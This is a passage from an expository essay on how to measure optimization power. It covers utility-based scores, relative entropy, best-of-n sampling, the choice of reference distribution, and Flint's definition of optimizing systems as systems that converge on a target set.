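For the proof, let f(x) be the score for getting outcome x for certain. Every distribution P is a mixture of such certainties, so by convex-linearity, OP must be the average of f(x), weighted by P. If we treat f as a utility function, it ranks all lotteries exactly as u does, by strict monotonicity (and continuity, for ties). By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the standard result that defines utilities by choices between lotteries, f must therefore equal u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

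The fourth requirement, that the score be zero when P = Q, determines the constant. It means that f must average zero under Q, so f(x) = (u(x) − E_Q(u))/s. The two invariance requirements mean that rescaling u can't change f, so s must scale with u. Conversely, any measure of this form meets all six requirements.

(Strictly, we have to exclude people who are indifferent between all outcomes. If we shrink a utility function towards zero, its score stays the same by the second requirement, but once all the utilities are equal, the fourth requires a score of zero. No measure can meet both without a jump.)

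For example, s could be the gap between the best and worst utilities. For the three equally likely prizes, the expected utility is 3.67 and the gap is 10, so winning the bicycle scores 0.63 and winning coffee scores −0.27. These scores stay the same under any rescaling, but they are only expected utilities in a fixed unit. For a given person and reference distribution, the choice of s doesn't affect which of two plans scores higher or the ratio between two gains.

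Altair's formula nearly fits this pattern. In a version that compares two distributions instead of following one over time, s is |E_Q(u)|. Doubling the utilities doubles s, but adding a constant to them also changes it. This version therefore meets every requirement except invariance under translation.

Proposition 1 leaves open whether a good measure exists, because the six requirements are consistent with each other apart from the indifferent case. The conflict comes from a seventh requirement, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". By "not weird" they mean that it shouldn't be brittle in the way the utility-weighted ranking was, and by "interesting" that it should lead to insights that would be much harder to reach by thinking about utility directly. They want it to be more like information, which is derived from probability but gives us new insight, than like an odds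 ratio. They consider this the most important requirement and the hardest to formalize. A cleverly chosen s might still turn out to be interesting, so they describe their result as only "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet all seven.

The choice of s makes some difference. The gap between the best and worst outcomes is an unreliable scale, because adding an impossible disaster widens it. Commenters on both Altair's post and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested using a standard deviation instead. If s is the standard deviation of utility under the reference distribution, outcomes of probability zero have no effect, and winning the bicycle scores 1.41 standard deviations. This fails when the reference distribution leaves no uncertainty about utility, since s is then zero. Otherwise it is a sensible way to report a gain in expected utility, and the commenter who proposed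 it for this purpose recommended abandoning bits altogether.

Even with a good unit, scores may not be comparable between goals. Another commenter imagines two agents that are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other an impossible one. A measure could give them the same score because they are equally capable, or give a higher score to the one that succeeds. The reply was that the agent with the easy goal probably has more optimization power. Comparing the two may be unfair, but we can still want each agent's score to stay the same when we rescale its own utilities.

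### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, suggested giving up convex-linearity. He starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The action's optimization power is then the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least the same expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that minimum does not count.

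MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use relative entropy for the disturbance. For an improvement, the measure is

OP⁺ = the minimum of D(Q||R) over all distributions R with E_R(u) ≥ E_P(u).

Take a fair coin and a person who wants heads. If they raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4, the nearest distribution that does as well is the one they produced, so the score is

½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) ≈ 0.21 bits.

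If they bias a second coin in the same way but don't care how it lands, the total disturbance doubles to 0.42 bits and the score stays at 0.21.

The order of the two distributions matters a great deal when the coin is strongly biased. At a 3/4 probability of heads, D(R||Q) gives 0.19 bits, almost the same as D(Q||R), the formula as written. At 99%, the formula as written gives 2.33 bits and the reversed one gives 0.92. If heads is certain, the formula as written gives infinity, because tails has a positive probability under Q and none under R. The reversed formula gives one bit, as does the ranking measure for heads. The formula as written therefore grows without limit as heads becomes more reliable. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 1.65 bits, even though expected utility hardly changes.

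OP⁺ is zero whenever expected utility falls, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel add a negative half. It is the smallest disturbance that would restore an expected utility at least as high as the original:

OP⁻ = the minimum of D(P||R) over all distributions R with E_R(u) ≥ E_Q(u).

The full measure is OP⁺ − OP⁻, where at least one term is always zero. Gains and losses are not symmetric. Reducing the probability of heads to 1/4 scores −0.19 bits, and making tails certain scores −1 bit, whereas making heads certain scores infinity.

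The measure correctly orders the three distributions in the example that the ranking measure got wrong. The outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the reference distribution. Getting the middle outcome for certain gives an expected utility of 3. The least disturbing way to reach that expected utility is to change the probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the certain middle outcome scores 0.14 bits. The reference distribution scores zero, and the even chance of best or worst scores −0.02 bits.

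MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state in Proposition 2 that the full measure meets all of the requirements except convex-linearity. Their argument works for gains, where the score depends on P only through its expected utility. They say that the case of losses is similar, but the score for losses depends on the whole of P. In the same example, an even chance of the best or worst outcome has an expected utility of 2 and scores −0.02 bits. A one-in-three chance of the worst outcome and a two-in-three chance of the middle one has the same expected utility but scores −0.05 bits. A lottery close to the second one, with slightly higher expected utility, would still score below the first, which breaks strict monotonicity.

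They mention that OP⁻ suits accidental damage, and that one could instead measure deliberate harm by the smallest disturbance to the reference distribution that would make things as bad. This version depends on P only through its expected utility, so it avoids the problem.

Without convex-linearity, single outcomes no longer have scores that we can average. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether to leave the first coin alone or bias it to 99% heads. The scores for the two options average 1.16 bits, but the overall probability of heads is 74.5%, which scores only 0.20 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare losing the outcome scores to having entropy without information. They think the loss may not matter to people who never liked the analogy with information theory.

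### Difficulty, desirability and successive acts

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned the fourth and fifth requirements, which tie the score to expected utility. Suppose you want to maximize your income, and a menial job pays more than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. Under strict monotonicity, the job scores higher than the robbery, but a successful robbery may not take less optimization power. The commenter argued that optimization power should reflect how difficult a result is to achieve, which is different from how desirable it is.

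The reply accepted that this was reasonable but offered two counterpoints. First, we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, and your ability to commit a robbery may not be very impressive if you would neither enjoy it nor make much money from it. Second, a desirable result could roughly indicate that a person had many options, since people try to get what they want, not to make things difficult.

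Neither point makes desirability a measure of difficulty. Garrabrant's proposal comes closer to combining the two, since it measures how much the world would have to change to produce a result this good. But it would still score the job above the robbery, because the score depends on the easiest way to do equally well, regardless of how hard the chosen way was. In a later reply, one participant thought the fourth and fifth requirements could probably be dropped, but that this would first require a clearer idea of what the measure was for.

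Altair doubts that utilities belong in a measure of optimization. He thinks agents need utility functions because they choose between actions with uncertain results, but natural selection and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks) move a state up an ordering without comparing lotteries. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel list this doubt among the reasons their project may be misguided. Another is that utility may already be the right measure of optimization, which would leave nothing further to derive from it. They also worry that following Shannon's example might put form over substance, and that it may be better to start from specific uses for a measure.

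*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* raises the opposite problem for Altair. Comparing optimizers with uncertain results by their expected number of bits is expected-utility maximization again, with bits as the utility function.

The question that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found most promising is how to add up successive acts. Shannon required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each, and they think something similar should hold for optimization. One possibility is that if one act changes Q into P and a second changes P into P′, then

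OP(Q, P′, u) = OP(Q, P, u) + OP(P, P′, u).

Gains in expected utility add up in this way if the unit s is the same at each step, as it is when s is the gap between the best and worst utilities. If s is the standard deviation under the current reference distribution, it changes after the first act, so the gains no longer add up.

Garrabrant's measure also fails, because the scores of successive steps don't add up to the score of the whole change. Raising the probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits, and raising it from 3/4 to 9/10 scores another 0.13, but raising it directly from 1/2 to 9/10 scores 0.74. The scores of independent acts don't add up either. If a person wants as many heads as possible from two fair coins and biases each to 3/4, the pair scores 0.38 bits, although each coin alone would score 0.21. The pair scores less because the least disturbing way to get the same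 expected number of heads is to make the coins match more often, which the person had no reason to do.

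## Relative entropy and the choice of a reference distribution

Garrabrant's measure uses relative entropy to find the smallest change that would do as well as the actual one. John Wentworth proposes measuring the relative entropy of the actual change instead. If Q is the reference distribution of some variables and P is their actual distribution, his measure of the optimization power applied to them is D(P||Q). It requires no utility function or ranking of outcomes, and the scores of independent acts add up. For example, if someone tilts two boxes of marbles independently, the total score is the sum of the scores for each box.

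P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more probable an outcome is with the optimizer than without it, so its logarithm is the number of bits of evidence the outcome gives for the optimizer's presence. Relative entropy, D(P||Q), is the average of this number when the optimizer is present. The objection about p-values doesn't apply to it, because it compares the probabilities of the outcome itself, not of getting something at least as good. The order of P and Q matters because D(Q||P) is instead the average evidence for the optimizer's absence when it is absent.

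### Changes that do not look like optimization

Because the measure does not depend on goals, it counts some changes that few people would call optimization. One critic gives the example of a bell curve that moves far away without becoming narrower, so that there are as many likely outcomes as before. If the curve has standard deviation σ and moves by δ, the relative entropy is δ²/(2σ²) nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Suppose the temperature of an unheated room varies around 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A heater that raises the whole curve by 3 degrees scores 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. An open window that lowers it by 3 degrees gets the same score.

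The heater's score seems reasonable if the occupants want a warmer room. The scores for changes in the width of the curve are harder to defend. A thermostat that keeps the average at 15 degrees and halves the standard deviation scores 0.46 bits, while a faulty one that doubles it scores 1.16 bits.

A uniform reference distribution removes both oddities, because relative entropy then equals the drop in entropy, as it did on the level table. If there are N outcomes and each has reference probability 1/N, the log-ratio for an outcome is log₂ N + log₂ P(x), and averaging it gives

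D(P||Q) = log₂ N − H(P).

With a uniform reference, shifting a curve without changing its shape doesn't affect the score, and spreading it out lowers the score. The critic therefore suggests that we might always want a uniform reference. But a uniform reference doesn't account for the table's lean in the marble example, so tilting the box with the lean would score as much as tilting it against.

The number of bits also depends on how people describe the outcomes. Suppose a machine cuts cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and someone adjusts it so that every cube has sides shorter than 1 cm. If all side lengths are equally likely under the reference distribution, the adjustment amounts to at least one bit. If all volumes are equally likely, it amounts to at least three, because a 1 cm cube has an eighth of the volume of a 2 cm cube.

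Relative entropy doesn't depend on a goal, but it limits how much a change in distribution can advance any goal. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) studies how much developers can raise the average rating of a language model's answers by changing their distribution. If the ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ under the original model, a change with a relative entropy of D nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2D). (The result also covers other distributions with similarly thin tails.) Shifting a bell curve by δ without changing its width gives D = δ²/(2σ²), so the shift exactly reaches this limit. The critic's example therefore raises the average as much as any change with the same relative entropy could.

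### Keeping the best of n draws

The ranking measure scores an outcome by how unlikely the reference distribution was to produce one at least as good. It can give a very different number from relative entropy for the same act. The two are easy to compare when the act is drawing n outcomes from the reference distribution and keeping the best. Developers of language models call this best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, a rating program scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

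Assume that no two outcomes tie, and let U be the reference probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For a single draw from the reference distribution, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since one draw in ten lands in the best tenth, and likewise for any other fraction. The ranking score in nats is −ln U, which exceeds t when U is below e^(−t). This happens with probability e^(−t).

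The lifetimes of light bulbs follow the same distribution if the bulbs don't age and last one year on average. The best of n draws has the highest score, so its expected score equals the expected lifetime, in years, of the last of n bulbs to fail. While all n are burning, the first failure takes 1/n of a year on average. The remaining n − 1 bulbs are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1), and the last bulb takes a full year. The expected ranking score in nats is therefore the harmonic number

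H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For the relative entropy, let V = 1 − U be the share of the reference distribution that is worse than the outcome. All n draws have V below v with probability vⁿ. For the best draw, V therefore has density n·vⁿ⁻¹, whereas for a single draw the density is 1 everywhere. The log-ratio of the two is ln n + (n − 1) ln V. For the best draw, −ln V exceeds t with probability e^(−nt), so its average is 1/n. Averaging the log-ratio then gives

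D(P||Q) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Mroueh reaches the same formula by comparing the longest of n such lifetimes with a single one, and also gives the result for the reversed order, n − 1 − ln n. In bits, the three quantities are:

| Draws | Expected ranking score | Relative entropy | Reversed relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
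| 16 | 4.88 | 2.65 | 17.64 |
| 256 | 8.84 | 6.56 | 359.89 |

With one draw there is no selection, and only the ranking score is above zero. For large n, the ranking score and the relative entropy both rise by about one bit each time n doubles, and the gap between them approaches 2.28 bits. The reversed relative entropy grows almost in proportion to n because it averages over the reference distribution, where poor outcomes are common, and keeping the best of many draws makes them extremely rare.

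A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested correcting the ranking measure by subtracting the expected score that the process would get if its own distribution were the reference. Without ties, this expected score is always 1.44 bits, so after the correction a single draw scores zero and the best of 16 scores 3.43 bits. That is still higher than the relative entropy, but the correction allows negative scores for processes that do worse than chance.

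The two measures also differ on lucky results. With 16 draws, the density 16·v¹⁵ is never more than 16 times the reference density, so no outcome can give more than four bits of evidence that someone selected it. If one of the 16 draws is a one-in-a-million success, it has a ranking score of about 20 bits, which reflects how good the result was, but a log-ratio of just under four bits, which reflects how much selection raised its probability.

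If the ratings follow a bell curve, keeping the best of 16 raises the average rating by 1.77 standard deviations. Mroueh's limit for any change with the same relative entropy, 2.65 bits, is 1.92 standard deviations, so this crude method gets most of the possible improvement.

The formula for relative entropy is exact only when outcomes are continuous and there are no ties. Several papers on language models had treated it as always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved this with a fair coin for which heads is the better outcome. The best of n flips is heads unless all of them land tails, so the probability of heads is 1 − 2^(−n). The relative entropy never exceeds one bit, but the formula gives 2.65 bits at n = 16 and grows without limit.

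Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound when there are finitely many outcomes with different ratings, and Mroueh extended the proof beyond finite sets. The error is small when the same outcome is unlikely to be drawn twice. If no outcome has a reference probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For 16 answers from a model whose most likely answer has a probability of at most one in a million, the error is less than a thousandth of a bit.

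### The cost of a guarantee

Best-of-n sampling makes good outcomes likely but doesn't guarantee them. The best of 16 draws lands in the top sixteenth of the reference distribution only 64% of the time.

Suppose instead that a process always produces an outcome above some threshold, and that the reference distribution does so with probability q. Let R be the reference distribution restricted to outcomes above the threshold, so that Q(x) = q·R(x) for each of them. Dividing P(x) by Q(x) and averaging the logarithm gives

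D(P||Q) = log₂(1/q) + D(P||R).

Relative entropy is never negative, so the guarantee needs at least log₂(1/q) bits, which is four bits for the top sixteenth. A process achieves this minimum if it rules out every outcome below the threshold and keeps the relative odds of the rest unchanged. If it also changes those odds, it needs more bits.

Every outcome above the threshold also has a ranking score of at least log₂(1/q), so the two measures agree on the minimum. They differ again when the process is unreliable. If the threshold has a reference probability of 1/1024, a guarantee takes ten bits. A process that succeeds half of the time has an expected ranking score of at least five bits. To find the smallest relative entropy it could have, we can treat all successes as one outcome and all failures as another:

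½ log₂(½ ÷ 1/1024) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ 1023/1024) ≈ 4.0 bits.

Going from an even chance of success to certainty therefore takes more relative entropy than getting to an even chance in the first place.

### Choosing what happens without the optimizer

All these numbers depend on the reference distribution Q. Wentworth's mathematics works with any Q, and he lists several. One could compare the optimizer's outputs with uniformly random outputs, or with outputs that are independent of one another. For a trained neural network, one could use the outputs of a randomly initialized network. For a step-by-step search, one could use the first outputs it tries.

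The choice of reference distribution changes what relative entropy measures. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one measures what training changed. Comparing it with a uniform distribution over outputs also counts any regularities that come from the network's design. Comparing a search's later outputs with its first ones measures what the later steps added, but not how well the search chose its starting point.

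Suppose an online game reads 10,000 binary inputs per second, each recording whether a key is down, or 36 million inputs in an hour. If the reference distribution is a fair coin toss for each input, a player who carries out a fixed plan for the hour scores 36 million bits. Someone who leaves the room for the hour gets the same score, because never touching a key is also one of the 2^36,000,000 equally likely sequences.

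In the discussion of Wentworth's measure, one participant pointed out that real games don't generate random inputs when a player walks away. An idle player, who sends only zeros, would be a more natural reference. But any key press then has a reference probability of zero, so the score is infinite for anyone who presses a key, regardless of how well they play.

One could allow the idle player a small chance of pressing keys by accident, but the score then depends on that chance. Suppose the plan consists of 5,000 recorded key presses. If each input has a one-in-a-million chance of being an accidental press, carrying out the plan scores about 100,000 bits. If the chance is one in a billion, the same player scores about 150,000. It is hard to see how to choose the right chance.

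Another participant proposed an "instinctual" player, who reacts out of habit without trying to achieve anything. A statistical model trained on the records of many players to predict each input from the previous few might approximate such a player. This avoids most of the infinities, but anybody who plays exactly like the model scores zero, even if the model was trained on experts. This reference is better for comparing one player with others than for measuring all the optimization in a player's actions.

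Giving every conceivable outcome equal weight is still a choice of reference distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a list of outcomes containing "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and a vast number of ways they might break. If every outcome counts equally, anything that prefers the first appears to be a very powerful optimizer, even though it has done nothing. The commenter argues that every measure needs a prior for what would otherwise have happened, and that people who try to avoid one still use one but pretend it is objective. The example of the cubes supports this, since treating all sizes equally requires choosing between lengths and volumes.

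### An observer who knows everything

Garrett Baker raises the worry that nothing would be an optimizer to a person who knew everything. In the same comments, he objects that learning more about how an agent works shouldn't make its results objectively less optimized. Otherwise, a programmer who knows exactly where an optimization algorithm will end up would have to conclude that it isn't optimizing.

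*[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises the same problem for the idea that optimization pushes the world into improbable states. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path years ahead, so its collision with a planet may not be improbable. Many people would call Elon Musk a powerful optimizer, yet a good enough predictor wouldn't have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded.

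Altair replies to Baker that the measure is how surprised you would be by the outcome if you believed there was no optimizer, whether or not you actually believe that. Taking the optimizer into account makes its success unsurprising but doesn't change the reference probability, so the tidying robot still scores 11 bits when its builder is certain that it will succeed.

A version of Baker's objection also applies when the observer knows exactly what would have happened without the optimizer. Q then gives one outcome a probability of 1 and every other outcome 0. The relative entropy is zero if that outcome occurs and infinite if any other does. The ranking measure can also only be zero or infinite. An observer who knows everything can still see that the optimizer made a difference, but can't express its size in bits. Any finite positive score therefore depends on some uncertainty about what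 would have happened without the optimizer.

Baker was not satisfied with Altair's reply and compared the measure to defining an atom as present when the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world well. Nobody could build a theory of atoms on that definition. Another reader found a similar difficulty in thermodynamics. If entropy reflects only our uncertainty, we seem to be saying that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain about them.

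A commenter on the asteroid example argues that the asteroid does optimize, because without it there would have been no collision. On this view, the collision has a low reference probability and the asteroid gets a high score. But so does the cause of any other event that would otherwise have been unlikely, so this doesn't help distinguish optimizers from other causes.

It also makes scores hard to divide among several causes. The post asks whether the Bible optimizes the world or its authors deserve the credit. A commenter replies with the example of a ten-link chain. The chain would fail if any link were removed, so each link is 100% responsible for holding it together, and the shares of responsibility add up to 1,000%. Similarly, removing the Bible and removing its authors could each account for the same bits, so adding the two scores would count those bits twice.

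### Forgetting the agent

Altair's reply assumes that the observer knows how to imagine the world without the optimizer. Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, doubts that there is a general way to do this. He discusses Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident that they will arrive.

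To apply the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, the visitor could imagine the friend turning at random. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport, arriving there scores 15.8 bits. But the visitor expects the friend to reach the airport whichever route is correct, and given that expectation, arriving scores almost nothing. To get the 15.8 bits, the visitor has to drop the belief that the friend is trying to get to the airport and keep all the others.

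Demski suspects that an algorithm for this would need an "agency detector", because it would have to draw a line around the agent before selectively forgetting it. He therefore regards the measure as a way to check agents that somebody has already located, not to find them.

In the comments, Altair says that forgetting isn't always necessary. A hiker who expects a natural forest behind a hill but finds a grid of suburban houses can use that expectation as the reference, since it didn't include any builders. To judge how competent a friend is, one can imagine a typical person in the friend's place. For a more general reference, Altair proposes averaging over all the paths a system could take through its possible states. The path being examined is part of this average, but the others outweigh it. He accepts that this requires a way to weight the paths, and thinks optimization is only meaningful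 relative to some expectation.

Demski agrees that people can often imagine an agent's absence well enough, but doubts that a satisfying mathematical rule for it exists. His alternative starts from the observer's honest beliefs. Alice regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if she would choose the same action as Bob, supposing she had that goal herself and learned which action he had chosen. For example, if Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she would copy his bet.

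This test gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits. Demski hoped to recover degrees by asking whose choice Alice would still follow after learning someone else's, but a commenter found a case where these comparisons don't form a consistent order. Suppose Alice is betting on a hidden coin. Yvonne sees the coin and names the wrong side a quarter of the time. Zoe names the wrong side one time in a hundred. Xavier tells Alice only whether Zoe has made a mistake. Alice would follow Yvonne over Xavier and Zoe over Yvonne. But if she heard from both Zoe and Xavier, she would bet against Zoe whenever Xavier reported a mistake.

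The test also works poorly for agents less capable than the observer. A strong chess player wouldn't copy a beginner's moves, and Altair objects that children are clearly agents even though he does everything more competently than they do. Demski suggests judging such agents from a more limited point of view, with less data or less time to think. This may work, but someone then has to choose how limited to make it, which is much like choosing a reference distribution.

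### Complexity instead of probability

Altair has also suggested using Kolmogorov complexity to avoid probabilities that depend on an observer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a state is the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of it. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that an ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what an observer knows about either. He thinks a system may objectively be undergoing optimization when the complexity of its state falls, but says he is still working through the mathematics.

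Complexity doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge, but it depends slightly on the programming language, and no algorithm can calculate it for every state. Counting programs also reintroduces a uniform reference distribution. Suppose writing out each state of a system in full takes N bits. There are fewer than 2^(N−c) programs shorter than N − c bits, so fewer than one state in 2^c has a complexity below N − c. Reaching such a state therefore scores more than c bits on the ranking measure, if all states are equally likely under the reference distribution and simpler states rank higher.

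This makes low complexity a special case of the ranking measure, with simplicity as the goal. Many optimizers have other goals. For example, printing a novel on blank paper makes the paper's state more complex, and burning every copy to uniform ash might undo the increase.

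## Optimizing systems as systems that converge on a target

The ranking measure and relative entropy both compare what happened with what would have happened without the optimizer, so using either requires identifying the optimizer first. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, avoids this step by treating the builders of a house, their tools and their bricks as one physical system and looking at how the whole system changes over time.

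A configuration is a complete physical arrangement of a system. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of configurations, the target configuration set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also keep moving towards the same target set despite perturbations, which are disturbances along the way. A system is more robust if it can recover from more kinds of perturbation or from larger ones.

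The ranking measure scores one result, whereas Flint's definition depends on what the system would do from many starting points. If someone throws a dart with their eyes shut and has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of hitting the bullseye, a hit scores about 13 bits. But a slightly different throw would have missed, so the thrower and the dart are not an optimizing system with the bullseye as its target. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is part of an optimizing system, even if an observer who knows the valley expected that result and gives it almost no bits.

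### Which systems return after a disturbance

One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

The first step changes 1 to 1.004, and later steps bring the estimate closer to 1.41421. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and the estimate still converges to 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

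The basin excludes some of the numbers the variable can hold, although Flint takes it to include them all. Any estimate between 0 and about 15.87 leads to the square root of two. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.41421 instead, and an estimate of 0 stops the program, because the slope there is zero. Starting from 25, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate grows without limit.

Flint's other cases are physical:

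| System | Perturbation | Does it return? |
|---|---|---|
| Builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint | Someone removes walls overnight | Yes, the builders replace them |
| Ball in a valley | Someone moves or pushes the ball | Yes, if it stays in the valley |
| Tree in fertile soil | Someone cuts off a branch or fells the trunk | Yes, it regrows, though with different branches |
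| Moving billiard balls | Someone shifts one ball by a few inches | No, the balls stop in a different arrangement |
| Satellite in orbit | A push changes its velocity | No, it stays in the new orbit |
| Water in a capped bottle | Someone puts a water molecule outside | No, nothing brings it back |

Flint counts the first three as optimizing systems and the last three as not. The bottle cap comes from Daniel Filan, who used it as a counterexample to definitions that count anything as an optimizer if it keeps the world in a small set of states. A cap does keep water in a small space, but the basin and the target set are the same, because the cap only keeps in water that is already in the bottle.

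Robustness depends on the kind of perturbation. The ball can recover from almost any push, but it would stop rolling if it were changed into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust in some ways, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also adds weaknesses, since one wrong bit in the robot's memory could disable the robot.

A different wrong bit could make the robot push the ball uphill instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change gives it a new target while leaving it an optimizing system. The square-root program is retargetable, because changing the 2 in its formula to a 3 makes it converge on the square root of three. No such change would make a ball in an ordinary valley settle somewhere else.

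The robot and the ball also have what Flint calls duality, meaning that we can identify one part that does the optimizing and another that it acts on. A tree can't be divided this way, even into its DNA and everything else, because DNA does nothing without the cells around it, and damaging the copy in one cell hardly affects the tree's growth. Flint therefore thinks the question "is this part an optimizer?" often has no answer. Filan had asked whether a person's liver optimizes their income, since they couldn't earn money without it. Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Filan replied that the liver is clearly an optimizer, because it reliably performs its tasks in the body, but that it doesn't optimize income.

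### Attractors, energy and entropy

Dynamical systems theory studies how states change over time according to a fixed rule. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a wide range of starting points, and Flint acknowledges that his target set is essentially the same thing. An attractor can be a single resting state or a limit cycle, a loop of states that the system ends up repeating. Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, but this contradicts his analysis, because a satellite doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. A pendulum clock is a better example, since its mechanism restores the usual swing.

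A review of the essay argues that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a perturbation must still reach the target. This is true after a single push, but not if someone keeps carrying the ball back up the hill. Even for single pushes, it is useful to ask which physical disturbances leave a system inside its basin, since the answer explains why the builders are more robust than the ball.

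Taken literally, the definition also conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics. The sealed chamber will eventually run out of power, the house will decay, and after a very long time the chamber will contain only a uniform gas. Flint concedes that in this sense there are no optimizing systems, but he doesn't find the problem serious, because the same is true of every steady state that physicists study. He suggests either assuming an outside power source or requiring the system to approach its target only up to some time T.

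A commenter raises a harder problem, which appears long before the power runs out. Suppose a mushroom grows from fungal spores in a closed box of soil and air. Entropy has increased, so the mushroom, its surroundings and the heat it gave off have more possible microscopic arrangements than the original contents had. The target set is therefore larger than the basin.

In classical mechanics, two different microscopic states of a closed system never merge into one. When balls released from different places settle at the same point, the differences between their starting states remain in the motion of molecules in the ground and the air. The target set is small only if we count the ball's positions and ignore the molecules, much as Yudkowsky counted the switch and ignored the photon. Flint wants to describe every system by the arrangement of its atoms, but someone has to choose which features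 of that arrangement matter before a target set can be called small.

### How small the target must be

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin but doesn't specify how small. He considers the universe as a whole, which tends towards maximum entropy. Nearly all possible configurations are already close to that state, so the target set is almost as large as the basin, and he concludes that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. One reader concluded instead that a system which brings almost everything into its target set is a strong optimizer.

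In the comments, Flint suggests measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. We can express this in bits as log₂ of the basin's size divided by the target's. But by this measure, a program that sets a 64-bit variable to zero scores 64 bits, because it takes 2⁶⁴ possible values to one. Using a 128-bit variable doubles the score, although the task is no harder. A commenter points out that adding dummy variables that always reset to zero can make any system look arbitrarily powerful.

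The analysis also depends on where we draw the boundary between the system and its perturbations. A satellite in a low orbit slowly loses height because of air resistance, so it tends to end up as wreckage on the Earth's surface. With that as the target set, the satellite is an optimizing system, and a thruster that keeps it in orbit is a perturbation. If we include the thruster in the system and make the orbit the target, air resistance becomes the perturbation.

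Another commenter objects to requiring a basin larger than the target set. They imagine a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position, and which drops that goal once anything disturbs the pieces. If we describe the system by the position of the pieces, the basin and the target set are the same, as they are for the bottle cap. The requirement would then imply that the AI isn't optimizing, which seems wrong.

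### Black holes, speed and one-step solutions

One commenter asked about an example from Ramana Kumar, in which somebody adds a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy. Matter falls in from many starting positions, so the galaxy seems to become a system that optimizes for a big black hole. Flint accepts this and adds that a large planet that pulls in smaller ones would also qualify. He compares both to a ball rolling downhill and says his definition is therefore not yet a good definition of agency.

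The review considers this a serious gap because an agent can also learn, so it can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition that ignores learning puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI, although they need very different solutions. Rohin Shah had already suggested an extension of Flint's definition, in which an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment creates an optimizing system for the desired target. The object is more general if it can solve more, and more varied, tasks. This at least distinguishes an object that works in many environments from a valley that only guides balls.

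A commenter pointed out that someone who always wants to travel faster has no target set, because they will try to leave any state for a faster one. The commenter proposed replacing the target set with a utility function that the system tends to increase. Flint replied that every system would then be an optimizing system, since we can always find some preference ordering that its behaviour satisfies. Allowing only orderings with a short description seemed "quite dicey" to him. He also wanted to keep the idea that an optimizing system returns to its course after a disturbance.

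The commenter offered a rock in a box as a counterexample to Flint's reply. If someone moves the rock outside the box, it stays there, and it doesn't increase any utility function unless we allow a constant one that treats all states alike. Flint agreed, and the discussion moved him towards thinking a version with preferences was possible. It would need a measure of degree that gives zero for constant preferences and almost zero for a preference for high entropy, which nearly all states satisfy about equally well.

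Some algorithms compute their answer directly instead of approaching it gradually. To minimize x² − 6x + 11, a program can set the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and solve for x = 3. A critic argued that this is clearly optimization, even though no estimate improves over time. Flint replied that such methods are rare in practice, and that even the quadratic formula needs a square root, which computers usually find by repeated improvement. The critic answered that those repeated steps solve only part of the problem.

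Flint conceded that his definition doesn't match ordinary usage, which counts one-step methods as optimization. But one-step methods don't correct errors. If a fault changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through the calculation, the program outputs 4 instead of 3. Flint said he was mainly interested in processes that do recover, because he thinks they are central to agency. It therefore seems best to read his definition as describing one important kind of optimization.

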